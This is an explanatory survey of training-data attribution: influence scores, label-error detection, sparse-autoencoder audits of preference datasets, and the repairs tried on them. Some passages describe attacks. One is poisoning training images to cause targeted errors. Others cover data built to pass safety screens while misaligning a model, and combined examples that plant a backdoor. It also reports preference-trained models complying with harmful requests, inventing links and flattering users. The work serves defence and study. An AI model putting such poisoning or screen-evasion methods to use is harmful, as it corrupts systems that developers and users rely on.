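Here wᵢ is the set of weights at checkpoint i. A positive score means that z lowered the loss, which is the opposite of the sign convention in Koh and Liang's formula.

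A toy model has two weights, one checkpoint and a learning rate of 0.1. The gradient for a test input is (1, 2). The last column of the table gives each example's self-influence, which is its score when z′ is the example itself.

| Example | Gradient | Score for the test input | Self-influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1) | 0.1 × (2×1 + 1×2) = 0.4 | 0.1 × (2² + 1²) = 0.5 |
| B | (3, −4) | 0.1 × (3×1 − 4×2) = −0.5 | 0.1 × (3² + 4²) = 2.5 |

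Training on A lowers the test loss by about 0.4, and training on B raises it by about 0.5. B's self-influence is five times A's, so B's label is the one to check.

The two methods can disagree about the same example. Suppose the training loss curves four times as sharply along the second weight as along the first, so that H is diagonal with entries 1 and 4. Koh and Liang's formula then gives −2.5 for A and −1 for B, so both examples help. B did its harm through the second weight, but it now has less effect on that weight because moving it raises the loss on the other examples more sharply. B still has the higher self-influence.

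TracIn also relies on approximations. The survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) points out that its derivation assumes the model trains on one example at a time by plain gradient descent, which is unrealistically slow. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) adds that using only a few checkpoints may make the scores less accurate. The choice of checkpoints also affects which errors TracIn finds. In an image classifier, Garima and colleagues found that an early checkpoint exposed more mislabelled deer and frogs and a later one more mislabelled trucks, probably because the network learned the classes at different times.

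### Why self-influence points to label errors

Near the end of training, the model fits most examples well and their gradients are small. According to *DiffInf* (2026), mislabelled examples keep large gradients and therefore have high self-influence. For example, the model learns what a cat looks like from thousands of photographs, so it can fit a cat labelled "truck" only by adjusting its weights for that one image.

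A rare example with a correct label can also have high self-influence, because few other training examples support it. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) treats high self-influence as typical of both outliers and mislabelled data, and *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (2025) interprets it as a sign that an example is surprising or hard for the model to fit.

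In the worked example from the start of the report, a horse with a tag scored 2.5 and a horse without one scored −0.5. If the classifier converts scores to probabilities with the usual logistic function, and each detected property counts as 1, the untagged horse has about 45 times the self-influence of the tagged one. Yet its label is correct, and the developer needs more photographs like it. Deleting the examples with the highest self-influence without looking at them would therefore make the model depend on the tag even more.

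Scoring training examples against a misclassified test image can also confuse mislabelled examples with unusual ones. *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* (2026) flipped some labels in two datasets and, for one misclassified test image from each, listed the ten most harmful training examples. All ten had flipped labels in the handwritten digit dataset, but only three did in the chest X-ray dataset, where the harmful examples included scans with odd patterns or artefacts. The comparison rests on only one test image per dataset, but the difference is plausible because medical scans vary in many more ways than digits do.

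### Experiments with flipped labels

Researchers test a ranking by flipping some labels and counting how many a reviewer would catch. Koh and Liang flipped the labels of a random 10% of a spam filter's 4,147 training emails. They then simulated a reviewer who checks the emails with the highest self-influence first and corrects any wrong label. After checking the same number of emails, this reviewer had caught more errors than one who started with the emails on which the model had the highest loss, and both had caught more than one who checked at random.

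Their formulas suggest why. For this kind of classifier, self-influence has the size

p² × xᵀH⁻¹x

where p is the probability the model gives to the answer opposite the recorded label, and x is the email as a list of numbers. Ranking by loss uses only p. The second factor is large for an email unlike the rest, which can therefore move the weights a long way. This factor directs the reviewer towards errors that do more damage, but it also raises the rank of unusual emails with correct labels.

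Garima and colleagues ran a harder test on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. They trained a network on the correct labels, then gave 10% of the images the wrong label to which this network assigned the highest probability. These 5,000 errors are more like the mistakes a person might make than random flips are. A reviewer who checked the top 20% of TracIn's ranking would have found more than 80% of the errors, and roughly four in ten of the images checked would have been mislabelled. The same amount of checking would have found less than 50% of the errors with influence functions or with another method, representer points. The influence functions were at some disadvantage because it was practical to compute them only for the network's last layer, although TracIn used only that layer as well.

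By then the network had memorised nearly all the wrong labels, with 99.6% accuracy on its training set. Its final loss on most of them must have been small, so much of the information about which labels were wrong would have come from earlier checkpoints. But the experiment did not include any ranking by loss, even one averaged over those checkpoints, so it doesn't show that TracIn's gradients were necessary.

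In a more recent test, *f-INE* (2025) mislabelled 20% of the MNIST digits. Its method, which aims to reduce the effect of randomness in training, found almost exactly as many errors as TracIn and on average 3.83% more than influence functions. The test again compared influence methods only with one another.

### Confident learning

Confident learning is the natural baseline, because it needs nothing from the model except predicted probabilities. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, describe the procedure:

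1. Split the data into parts, and predict each part with a model trained on the others, so that no model has memorised the label it is checking.
2. For each class, average the probability of that class over the examples labelled with it. This average is the class's threshold.
3. If an example's probability for some other class reaches that class's threshold, count it as probably belonging there. If several classes qualify, choose the most probable.
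4. Use the counts to estimate how many labels are wrong, then flag that many of the most doubtful examples.

The thresholds correct for classes on which the model is usually overconfident. Suppose the threshold is 0.9 for "cow" and 0.6 for "horse". A photograph labelled "horse" with a 0.7 probability of "cow" keeps its label, even though the model rates "cow" as more likely, because the model usually gives real cows a higher probability than that. A photograph labelled "cow" with a 0.65 probability of "horse" counts as a probable error.

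Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, applied the method to ten widely used test sets of images, text and audio. Five paid workers reviewed each flagged example, except in the two largest datasets, where they reviewed a random sample of the flagged examples. The researchers counted a label as wrong if fewer than three of the five workers agreed with it. The table shows six of the ten datasets.

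| Dataset | Examples checked | Labels found wrong | Share of checked | Estimated errors in the whole set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 100 | 15 | 15% | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 275 | 54 | 20% | 0.54% |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs) | 2,235 | 585 | 26% | 5.85% |
| ImageNet (photographs) | 5,440 | 2,916 | 54% | 5.83% |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 1,310 | 725 | 55% | 2.90% |
| QuickDraw (sketches) | 2,500 | 1,870 | 75% | 10.12% |

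The average error rate across all ten datasets was at least 3.3%, a lower bound because nobody checked the examples that the method had not flagged. The errors also include more than clearly wrong labels. Of the 2,916 ImageNet errors, the workers agreed on the method's suggested label for 1,428. They saw both the recorded class and the suggested one in 597, and could not agree on most of the others.

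About half of the examples that confident learning flagged had correct labels, and the cleanest datasets produced the most false alarms. These false alarms included a close-up of part of an old sewing machine and a view of a runway from inside a cockpit, labelled as an aeroplane. Rare but correctly labelled examples are therefore a problem for confident learning as well as for self-influence.

Northcutt and colleagues found that correcting the label errors did not change how models ranked on ImageNet or CIFAR-10, but that the rankings were sensitive to the share of mislabelled images. On those images, larger models reproduced the wrong labels more often than smaller models did, and gave the right answer less often. If mislabelled images became 6% more prevalent in ImageNet's test set, ResNet-18 would outperform the larger ResNet-50 on corrected labels.

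### Plain loss against more elaborate rankings

*Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (Pickler, Kamassury and Silva, 2025) compared confident learning with rankings based on loss. A simulated reviewer checked exactly as many examples as there were errors, so a perfect ranking would leave no errors. The table gives the percentage of errors that remained. The margin method averages the model's probabilities over every pass through the training data, then subtracts the recorded class's average from the highest average among the other classes. The confident learning column is for a version that sets a separate quota of errors for each class.

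| Dataset | Labels wrong | Final loss | Average loss | Margin | Confident learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, random wrong class | 20% | 9.0 | 7.5 | 7.2 | 9.3 |
| CIFAR-10, one fixed wrong class | 20% | 13.3 | 15.6 | 6.1 | 33.1 |
| CIFAR-10N, human errors | 9% | 33.9 | 26.3 | 23.4 | 37.4 |
| Clothing1M, real errors | 38% | 32.3 | 32.1 | 28.4 | 38.4 |
| Food-101N, real errors | 19% | 43.8 | 36.2 | 35.1 | 44.7 |

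Ranking by final loss did at least as well as confident learning in every row, and it needs only one model. Confident learning flags a set of examples instead of ranking them all, so a fixed number of checks might put it at a disadvantage. But even when Pickler and colleagues checked as many examples as confident learning had flagged, the margin method missed fewer errors.

Real errors were much harder to find than planted ones. Every method in the table missed at least 23% of the real errors, while the best missed only 6% to 7% of the planted ones. Experiments with flipped labels therefore probably overstate how well any of these methods would clean a real dataset.

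Pickler and colleagues did not test influence scores, and their results can't be compared directly with Garima and colleagues' 80% because the networks, the errors and the amount of checking were all different. For a developer who only wants to find wrong labels, averaged probabilities take little compute and are hard to improve on. Unlike loss and confident learning, influence scores can also connect a training example to a particular mistake, as they did with the four children in the hospital data.

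### How accurate the scores are

Koh and Liang's formula assumes that the model has reached the single lowest point of its training loss. That holds for simple models like their spam filter, but a deep network's loss has many low points, and training usually stops before reaching any of them. Even so, in one small network with 2,616 weights, the formula's estimates had a correlation of 0.86 with the results of retraining.

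Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, tested whether this success extends to other networks. On Iris, a dataset of 150 flowers, they used a network small enough that they could compute the exact Hessian. They removed influential examples one at a time, retrained, and compared the true order of importance with the order estimated by influence functions. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two orders match, was 0.97 for a network trained with weight decay and 0.508 without it. Widening the network's layer from 8 to 50 neurons lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and adding layers also lowered it. On ImageNet, even retraining gave noisy results, so they had no reliable ground truth for checking the estimates.

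In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) repeated the Iris experiment 50 times and found no significant effect of width or depth. They also question the test. To save time, researchers usually continue training from the trained weights with one example removed, rather than retraining from scratch. On MNIST, the loss jumped sharply during this stage, which suggests that the network had left its original minimum and settled in another. If so, the measured change reflects this move as well as the missing example, and a good estimate could fail the test.

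This reply casts more doubt on Basu and colleagues' explanation than on their warning. When Epifano and colleagues tested larger networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the estimates agreed with retraining only for the smallest network, as in the earlier work.

Garima and colleagues make a different objection, which applies even to a perfect estimate of the effect of removing an example. If a dataset contains two copies of a mislabelled image, removing one changes little because the other remains. Both copies therefore get low scores, although together they harm the model. TracIn instead scores each copy by the effect of the training steps that used it.

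Inaccurate scores can still help a reviewer find label errors, as long as the mislabeled examples rank near the top. Inaccuracy matters more when the goal is to find which example caused a particular mistake, so the reviewer should check by retraining without the suspected examples.

### Language models

Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *DATE-LM*, tested influence scores on language models with up to 8 billion parameters. In one task, they hid fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 harmless conversations and fine-tuned a model on the mixture. They then used each method to rank the training examples by their connection to a separate set of unsafe examples. In a second version, the harmless data included examples that resembled unsafe ones, such as polite refusals of toxic requests, which developers add to make models safer.

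The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B. A score of 1 means every unsafe example ranked above every harmless one, and a random order would score below 0.01.

| Method | Without look-alikes | With look-alikes |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of the model's activations | 0.989 | 0.585 |
| LESS, a gradient method designed for language models | 0.627 | 0.372 |
| Product of gradients, as in TracIn | 0.371 | 0.234 |
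| WildGuard, a ready-made safety classifier | 0.827 | 0.817 |
| Llama Guard 3, a ready-made safety classifier | 0.782 | 0.766 |

Comparing activations did better than both gradient methods, even though it needs no gradients. The look-alike examples hardly affected the safety classifiers but badly hurt the other three methods. Jiao and colleagues conclude that attribution methods are very sensitive to style, even where the intent of the text differs. A developer who deleted the examples these methods ranked highest would remove safety training data along with the unsafe examples. Classifiers only help when someone has already built one for the fault.

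The gradient methods did better at tracing facts. Earlier tests had favoured word matching, because the training text that supported a fact usually shared its wording with the model's answer. Jiao and colleagues broke this link by changing names in the training text, for example from Microsoft to Google, so that the model learned a false fact. For Llama 3.2 1B, word matching found 24% of the relevant examples in its top 50 results, activation similarity found 55% and gradient similarity found 58%. On the 8-billion-parameter model, activation and gradient similarity were practically equal.

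Gradient similarity is the plain product divided by the lengths of the two gradients. *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) notes that without this division, a few outliers with very large gradients can get too much credit or blame. In the two-weight example, dividing changes A's score for the test input to 0.8 and B's to −0.45, so B no longer has the larger effect. Jiao and colleagues found that similarity generally worked better than the plain product. But it can't be used to rank examples by self-influence, because every example has a similarity of 1 with itself.

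The computation required is another obstacle. Gradient similarity took 11 times as much computation as random selection when used to choose training data, and it did no better than simpler methods. Two approximations to influence functions could not run on the 8-billion-parameter model.

### Choosing examples to remove or poison

A developer can use the scores to decide which training examples to remove. Jiao and colleagues deleted the 30 examples that LESS ranked as most unsafe and retrained the model, which made it safer. In the fact-tracing task, removing the examples that attribution methods found also changed the model's factual answers the most. These experiments are better evidence than a ranking alone because they test whether the examples had the supposed effect.

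An attacker who can alter the training data can use the same calculation to cause errors. Koh and Liang extended their formula to measure how changing each pixel of a training image affects the loss on a chosen test image. Their attack uses projected gradient descent to raise this loss, altering the training image instead of the test image and retraining the model after each step.

"Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions" used influence functions to attack a classifier that distinguished dogs from fish. The classifier had 1,800 training images and classified 591 of 600 test images correctly. For each of the 591, the paper looked for changes to the training set that would make the model misclassify it. Altering one training image was enough for 335 of them (57%), two for 77%, and ten for all but one. In another experiment, altering one training image to attack 30 photographs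 of the same dog together made the model misclassify 16 of them.

The conditions favoured the attacker, who knew the whole model and retrained only its last layer. The changes were smaller than the rounding in an ordinary 8-bit image file, which made them invisible but meant that saving the image in that format would erase them.

The most effective images to alter were ambiguous or mislabelled, since the model had a high loss on them and they already had a lot of influence. One showed both a dog and a fish. Checking the examples with the highest self-influence may therefore remove some of the images most useful to an attacker. Koh and Liang also found that the altered images moved much further in the network's last layer of features than in their pixels, about as far as a typical image lies from the centre of its class. A developer might detect the attack in those features, even though the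 images look unchanged.

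## Text datasets examined through a language model's features

Influence scores connect a training example to one particular input. To find out what a whole text dataset would teach a model, researchers can run it through a language model whose features already have labels and record which features each text activates. A feature labelled "refuses a request" works like a tag, and a program can count how often that tag appears with each answer in the dataset. Researchers use the counts only to form hypotheses, which they then test by reading the texts or training a model on them.

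### Doubtful grammar labels and a telltale full stop

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, used 113 datasets of texts, each text labeled with the answer to a yes-or-no question. They ran the texts through the language model Gemma 2 9B, passed its activations at the end of each text through a sparse autoencoder, and looked for the features that best separated the "yes" texts from the "no" texts.

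One of the datasets was CoLA, a well-known set of English sentences labeled as grammatical or ungrammatical. A feature that seemed to respond to ungrammatical text matched the labels moderately well, with an AUC of 0.76. The researchers read the sentences that activated the feature but were labeled grammatical, and many looked ungrammatical. To estimate how many labels were wrong, they had three language models judge 1,000 random sentences and took the majority vote, which differed from the label for 25% of the sentences. Native English speakers had disagreed with 13% of the labels in an earlier check, so part of the 25% may be the language models' mistakes.

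Another dataset contained texts by people and texts by ChatGPT. One feature separated the two with an AUC of 0.82, although it responded mainly to full stops and other punctuation. It worked because the AI texts more often ended in a full stop and the human texts in a space. If a detector relied on this spurious cue, anyone could evade it by deleting the final full stop from an AI text.

Kantamneni and colleagues then looked for the same faults without the autoencoder, using logistic regression on the model's raw activations. This also picked out CoLA sentences with doubtful labels. When they ran the regression for the other dataset over 2.8 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of general text, it responded most strongly to punctuation. They had first found both faults with the autoencoder, but logistic regression would have been enough.

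The single CoLA feature did do better on the sentences whose labels the vote had contradicted. It agreed with the vote more often than a probe that used 128 features, and that probe did considerably better than logistic regression. This is probably because a single feature has almost nothing to adjust, so it is less able to learn the wrong labels than a classifier with many adjustable weights. But all three were about equally accurate on the sentences as a whole, so the single feature must have done worse on those with correct labels.

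The autoencoder probes gave no consistent advantage as classifiers when training examples were scarce, one answer was rare or some labels were wrong. Kantamneni and colleagues also could not reproduce the small advantage that Anthropic had reported in its study of harmful biology requests.

A feature's label can also mislead. One feature identified places in Italy almost perfectly, but its automatic description was "names of researchers and scientific authors". Another recognised the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 after translation into French. A developer who searched a multilingual dataset with that feature would miss most of the French examples without knowing it.

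### Odd combinations in Tulu 3's training data

Searching for one feature at a time requires a label to compare it with. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, a toolkit that first appeared in December 2025, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026) instead search for pairs of features that occur together for no obvious reason. They run every text through one "reader" model, Llama 3.3 70B, and record which of about 61,000 labelled features are active anywhere in the text. The reader can be different from both the model that generated the text and the model that will be trained on it.

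To measure how strongly features i and j go together, they use normalised pointwise mutual information:

NPMI = log[p(i, j) / (p(i) × p(j))] / −log p(i, j)

Here p(i) is the share of texts with feature i, and p(i, j) is the share with both. The score is 0 if the features are independent and 1 if they only ever occur together. Suppose that in 10,000 texts, one feature occurs in 100, another in 200, and both in 80. If the features were independent, they would occur together in about two texts. Their score is 0.76. Related features such as "dog" and "pet" often score high, so the program keeps only pairs whose labels are largely unrelated.

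Jiang and colleagues tested the method by hiding ten artificial texts with odd combinations, such as Croatian with many emojis or baseball rules in slang, among 990 ordinary ones. The method recovered the combinations. A language model asked to list surprising correlations in the same texts found the combinations only some of the time, depending on the order of the texts.

They then applied it to 10,000 examples from the data that the research institute Ai2 used to train its language model Tulu 3. Features for mathematics, lists and mathematical notation in the prompts occurred together with features for "hope" in the responses. When they read the examples, they found that many answers to maths problems contained the sentence "I hope it is correct". The language-model baseline did not find this pattern.

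The dataset alone could not show whether Tulu 3 had learned the habit or what would trigger it, so the researchers wrote new prompts that varied five properties the maths prompts had in common. Tulu 3 produced the sentence when a problem had several parts and involved a character, and sometimes did so for coding problems too. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which comes from the same base model, never produced it.

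The sentence came from a formatting instruction to the model that had written the training answers, and it is unclear whether Tulu 3's developers wanted their model to learn it. Because the wording was fixed, a count of repeated phrases might have found it too. The toolkit can find only concepts that its autoencoder represents. Jiang and colleagues found that using language models alone cost two to eight times as much as the toolkit for a related task, describing how two datasets differ.

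### What people's votes reward

Each example in a preference dataset consists of a prompt and two responses, one of which a person or another model has marked as better. Nobody records which property of the better response led to that choice, so a model trained on these examples may learn to favor any property that tends to correlate with being marked as better.

In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) look for these properties in seven preference datasets. For each pair of responses, they convert both into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent their content, and subtract one from the other. A small autoencoder then represents each difference using about 4 of 32 features. A language model describes each feature, and the researchers discard descriptions that don't predict the feature's activity on new pairs.

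For each remaining feature, they fit

P(A preferred) = σ(α + βz + γℓ)

where z measures how much more response A has the feature than response B, ℓ is the difference in length, and σ turns the sum into a probability. Including ℓ matters because people often prefer longer answers, and without it every property of long answers would seem popular. The table shows how much some features changed a response's chance of winning, with length held constant.

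| Dataset | Property of the response | Change in win rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with violent or illegal requests | −14 |
| PRISM | Won't give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |
| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 |

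LMArena is a public site where users compare chatbots. Its users tended to vote against refusals, often in favour of toxic content, whereas the people who rated HH-RLHF preferred responses that refused unethical requests. Developers often mix such datasets, and combining these two would train a model on conflicting preferences about refusals.

When the researchers corrected the harmful LMArena examples with this feature, the safety score on RewardBench 2 improved by 37%, with no loss in overall performance. RewardBench 2 tests reward models, which score responses and guide the training of other models, so the improvement is indirect evidence about how a chatbot would behave.

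The features capture only part of what people preferred. They predicted the preferred response with an average AUC of 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a fine-tuned language model whose predictions come without explanations. Movva and colleagues also left out maths, coding and other questions with right answers, because embeddings are unlikely to show whether an answer is correct. A feature that predicts votes may not be what the voters cared about, but a model can still learn it.

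### Predicting the effect of preference training

Movva and colleagues describe the votes, but how training on those votes changes a model also depends on what the model already does. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, therefore examined a preference dataset through the features of the model they planned to train, then trained it to test their predictions. Most of them work at Goodfire, an interpretability company that has a commercial interest in the results because it is building the method into a product called Silico.

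They used Dolci, the dataset with which Ai2 trained its Olmo 3 models. Ai2 first trains a model on example answers and then on about 260,000 preference pairs, using a method called direct preference optimisation (DPO). In theory, the best model that this second stage can produce gives response y to prompt x with a probability proportional to

π₀(y|x) × exp(r(x, y) / β)

Here π₀ is the probability under the starting model, r is the reward implied by the preferences, and β sets how strongly training keeps the model close to the starting model. Suppose 20% of the starting model's answers contain links, a link adds 1 to an answer's reward, and β is 0.5. Training then multiplies the odds of a link by e², or about 7.4, which raises the share of answers with links to 65%.

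The reward is a single number, but Bhalla and colleagues treat it as a sum of parts, one for each concept that separates preferred from rejected responses. To find those concepts across the whole dataset, they proceed as follows:

1. Run every preferred and rejected response through a sparse autoencoder, and group features that tend to be active together into concepts.
2. Group the preference pairs by topic, according to the concepts in either response. Ignore which response won.
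3. For each pair, give a feature +1 if it is clearly active only in the preferred response, −1 if only in the rejected one and 0 otherwise. Average these numbers over the features in a concept.
4. Subtract the average for all other pairs from the average for the topic.
5. Repeat the calculation on two halves of the data, keep the differences that have the same sign in both, and rank them by size.

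For example, suppose a topic has 100 pairs and the concept "refusal" consists of one feature. If the feature is active only in the preferred response in 10 pairs and only in the rejected response in 60, the topic's average is −0.5. If the average for pairs outside the topic is 0.1, the difference is −0.6, which suggests that training will make the model refuse less on this topic. Comparing the topic with other pairs is necessary because preferred responses are often longer, and longer responses activate more features of every kind.

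The second step also needs to ignore which response won. If the program grouped pairs by winner, it would separate the pairs that reward refusal from those that punish it, and then report as a finding the difference it had used to form the groups.

A second version of the search first groups prompts that activate similar features, then identifies which response concepts the preferences reward in each group. This can distinguish a dataset that rewards refusing dangerous requests from one that rewards refusing harmless requests for advice, a difference that might not show up in a count over the whole dataset. In both versions, a language model describes the groups and a person reads examples from them.

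To check the predictions, Bhalla and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on Dolci and compared its features on answers from before and after DPO. The predictions accounted for 90% of the variation in the actual changes for the search across the whole dataset (R² = 0.9), and 58% for the search by prompt. Many of the prompt groups make up only about 0.1% of the data, or some 260 pairs, which is often too few to change the model noticeably.

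Goodfire's announcement, *Predictive Data Debugging*, gives only the higher figure, although most of the surprising faults it describes came from the search by prompt. Both figures rely on the same autoencoder for the prediction and the outcome, and on prompts from the training dataset. They show that the features changed as expected, but not that the labels on those features were right.

A good fit also does not show that the autoencoder was necessary, because counting refusals in the preferred and rejected responses would also have predicted the change in refusals, at least roughly. Goodfire argues, plausibly, that a language model reading the dataset would have to guess what another model will learn from it, whereas features allow a direct measurement.

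### Faults in Dolci

The search across the whole dataset found many pairs in which the preferred response complied with a harmful request and the rejected one refused. The requests were often framed as fiction, such as a thriller whose plot needed illegal instructions. Standard safety tests confirmed that models complied with more harmful requests after DPO. The models also refused fewer harmless requests, so the training had made them less inclined to refuse in general.

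The search by prompt revealed narrower habits. When users asked for help with sensitive topics, the trained model added many more links, and manual inspection found that almost all of them were invented. Goodfire suggests the model had learned what a helpful answer looks like to a rater. The model also praised users who asked pseudo-profound questions about physics, even though its results on general flattery tests hardly changed. It became better at naming the benchmark a question came from, which makes its scores on such benchmarks harder to trust.

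The strangest group consisted of requests for fan fiction in which characters relaxing in a pond pass gas and kill the fish. The preferred responses contained the scene, and the rejected ones were polite refusals. After training, the model readily wrote such stories.

Ai2 (2026) distinguishes two uses of the method. For harmful requests, which researchers already had tests for, the method traced part of a known problem to individual preference pairs. It also found the fish stories, which nobody would have written a test for. Ai2 stresses that the work depended on access to the preference pairs, the intermediate models and the training recipes, all of which it publishes. Outsiders can't repeat this analysis on a model whose developer keeps its preference data private.

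### Repairs and the goblin test

Bhalla and colleagues tried four ways to stop a model from learning an unwanted concept. Filtering removes the examples, or the words within them, that express it. Reward shaping subtracts a penalty from the reward:

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) − λ × s(x, y)

where s measures how strongly the response shows the concept and λ sets the size of the penalty. Inoculation prompting adds an instruction during training that asks for the unwanted behaviour, so that the model can attribute the behaviour to the instruction, and then removes the instruction when the model is in use. Activation steering pushes the model's activations towards the concept during training, for a similar reason: if the model already shows the behaviour, training has less reason to strengthen it.

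They first tested the repairs on faults they had planted. In one case, they rewrote the answers to 5% of the prompts in the first training stage to mention goblins. For 5% of the prompts in the preference data, they also added pairs in which the preferred response mentioned goblins. The trained model then mentioned goblins in about half of its answers to unrelated test questions. All four repairs greatly reduced these mentions. Filtering out individual words worked less well for traits such as cheerfulness and overconfidence, which are spread across a whole response.

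The researchers knew about the goblins and built a detector for them from separate examples, so this experiment tests whether the problem can be repaired, not whether it can be discovered. Goodfire says its method also identified the goblins, but a simple word count would have found them too.

The results on Dolci's own faults were mixed:

| Fault | Search that found it | Result of the best repair |
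|---|---|---|
| Weaker refusal of harmful requests | Whole dataset | Refusals rose fairly consistently across four models |
| Invented links | By prompt | Significantly fewer, but still more than before DPO |
| Praise for nonsensical physics | By prompt | No significant reduction |
| Fish stories and similar fan fiction | By prompt | No significant reduction |
| Naming the source of a test question | By prompt | No significant reduction |

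Only reward shaping worked at all consistently for refusals, on models with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters. Raising the penalty, λ, can make a model refuse harmful requests more often than it did before DPO. Filtering can't do this because it only removes training examples that teach bad behavior. Setting the penalty too high lowers general performance.

The fan fiction shows why deleting examples may fail. The researchers removed the matching pairs from the preference data, yet training still strengthened the habit somewhat. They then found many more such stories in the data for the first training stage. They suggest that the model had already learned to write them, and that related examples in the preference data were enough to bring the habit out.

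Overlapping concepts are another difficulty. When Bhalla and colleagues tried to reduce only one kind of formatting, such as bold type, the model often used fewer tables and emojis as well. Repairs based on autoencoder features had fewer side effects than those based on linear probes, but they reduced the targeted formatting less. The researchers suspect that the autoencoder splits "bold" into several features for different contexts, so a repair that uses only some of them leaves the others in place.

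### Working back from a known behaviour

A developer who already knows what went wrong can skip the search for concepts. In Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri started from a fault in OLMo 2 7B, an earlier Ai2 model. After DPO, the model complied with some harmful requests when they included a formatting instruction, such as a word limit. It still refused the same requests without the instruction, and before DPO it had refused them with or without it.

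They collected 150 such requests and recorded the earlier model's activations on both its own refusal and the later model's answer. They subtracted the activations for the refusal from those for the answer and averaged the differences over the requests, which gave a direction for the change in behaviour. For each of 378,000 preference pairs, they also subtracted the activations for the rejected response from those for the preferred one. If a pair's difference points in nearly the same direction as the change in behaviour, measured by cosine similarity, the pair probably helped to teach the new behaviour.

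In the highest-ranked pairs, the preferred response complied with a harmful or explicit request and the rejected one refused. The researchers changed the dataset in three ways, retrained the model each time and measured harmful answers to 120 new prompts:

| Change to the preference data | Fall in harmful answers | Effect on general ability |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs | 63% | No loss on three benchmarks |
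| Swap the preferred and rejected responses in those pairs | 78% | Small loss in mathematics |
| Remove responses by 4 of the 20 models that wrote the data | 84% | No loss in mathematics |

The success of swapping suggests that many of the pairs were mislabeled, with the wrong response marked as better. The result for the four models suggests that a developer can sometimes fix such errors by checking where the data came from, without judging every pair.

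The researchers compared their ranking with two baselines, the gradient method LESS and a language model that rated each response's toxicity. The probe gave the largest reduction overall, but both baselines did better when the researchers removed the fewest pairs. Scoring the dataset cost about $30 with the probe, $320 with gradients and $500 with the language model. Those figures exclude the cost of building the probe, for which the researchers sampled and scored about 3.2 million responses.

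The lowest-ranked pairs trained the opposite behaviour, with a refusal marked as better. Every behaviour has a highest-ranked and a lowest-ranked example, so the ranking can't explain why the model followed one group and not the other. Goodfire also grouped test prompts and training pairs by similarity, without naming a behaviour first. These groups showed a general rise in compliance with harmful requests, but the researchers don't claim that the groups would have revealed the role of formatting instructions.

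The method extends persona vectors, which researchers including several at Anthropic introduced in 2025. A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that represents a character trait, such as flattery. Researchers compute it from the difference between activations for responses that show the trait and responses that don't. A developer can measure how much further a training answer lies along that direction than the model's own answer, and flag the examples that would push the model furthest. Persona vectors require naming the trait in advance, whereas Xiao and Aranguri's method requires only examples of the unwanted behaviour.

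### Data that passes a screen

All these methods assume that examples that teach a behaviour resemble it in some measurable way. Studies have found exceptions in emergent misalignment, where training a model on a narrow kind of harmful data makes it behave badly in unrelated areas.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders on four language models and found that training that causes emergent misalignment strengthened features related to deception, manipulation and sarcasm. Artificially activating single features made normal models misbehave in up to 62% of responses. Training on human-written documents that matched the features did not reliably make models misaligned, but training on instructions and responses that a language model had written from the same material did. Because the form of an example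 matters as well as its content, a screen that looks only for relevant content would flag many harmless documents.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute the idea that the model takes on a bad persona. They could predict where a model would misbehave from the distance between a test prompt and the training data in the original model's activations. Prompts closer to the training data tended to produce more bad behaviour, with an average rank correlation of −0.73. They found no general direction for misalignment that carried over from one misaligned model to another. If they are right, a filter built around a single direction may work for the case it was derived from but fail on others. Vetter and colleagues' steering results don't settle the matter, because activating a feature can cause bad behaviour even if training usually produces that behaviour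 another way.

Problems in a dataset are even harder to catch when someone hides them deliberately. In a stress test at Anthropic, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues showed that data can pass a safety screen and still misalign a small research model (*Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, 2026). The screen was similar to one that Anthropic uses in practice alongside other defences.

Checking examples separately can also fail because, according to *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), poisoned examples that have little or no effect alone can create a backdoor when combined with clean examples of the same kind. A developer who trains a test model on only the suspicious part of a dataset and sees nothing wrong could therefore approve data that would do harm in the full dataset.

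## Reports from systems in use

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published accounts of faults they had found in their own models. These faults arose during ordinary commercial development, and nobody planted them. In an older case, outsiders found a weakness in an antivirus product by examining its model.

### Natural language autoencoders

Someone still has to work out what each feature of a sparse autoencoder means, whereas a natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes an activation in sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, explain how they build one at Anthropic:

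1. Make three copies of a language model. Leave the first, called the target, unchanged, and record its activations at one layer as it processes text.
2. Train the second copy, the verbalizer, to turn an activation into a short description. The activation takes the place of one word in the verbalizer's prompt.
3. Train the third copy, the reconstructor, to turn the description back into the activation.
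4. Train the two together. Reward the verbalizer for descriptions that let the reconstructor recover the activation accurately, and adjust the reconstructor to reduce its remaining error.

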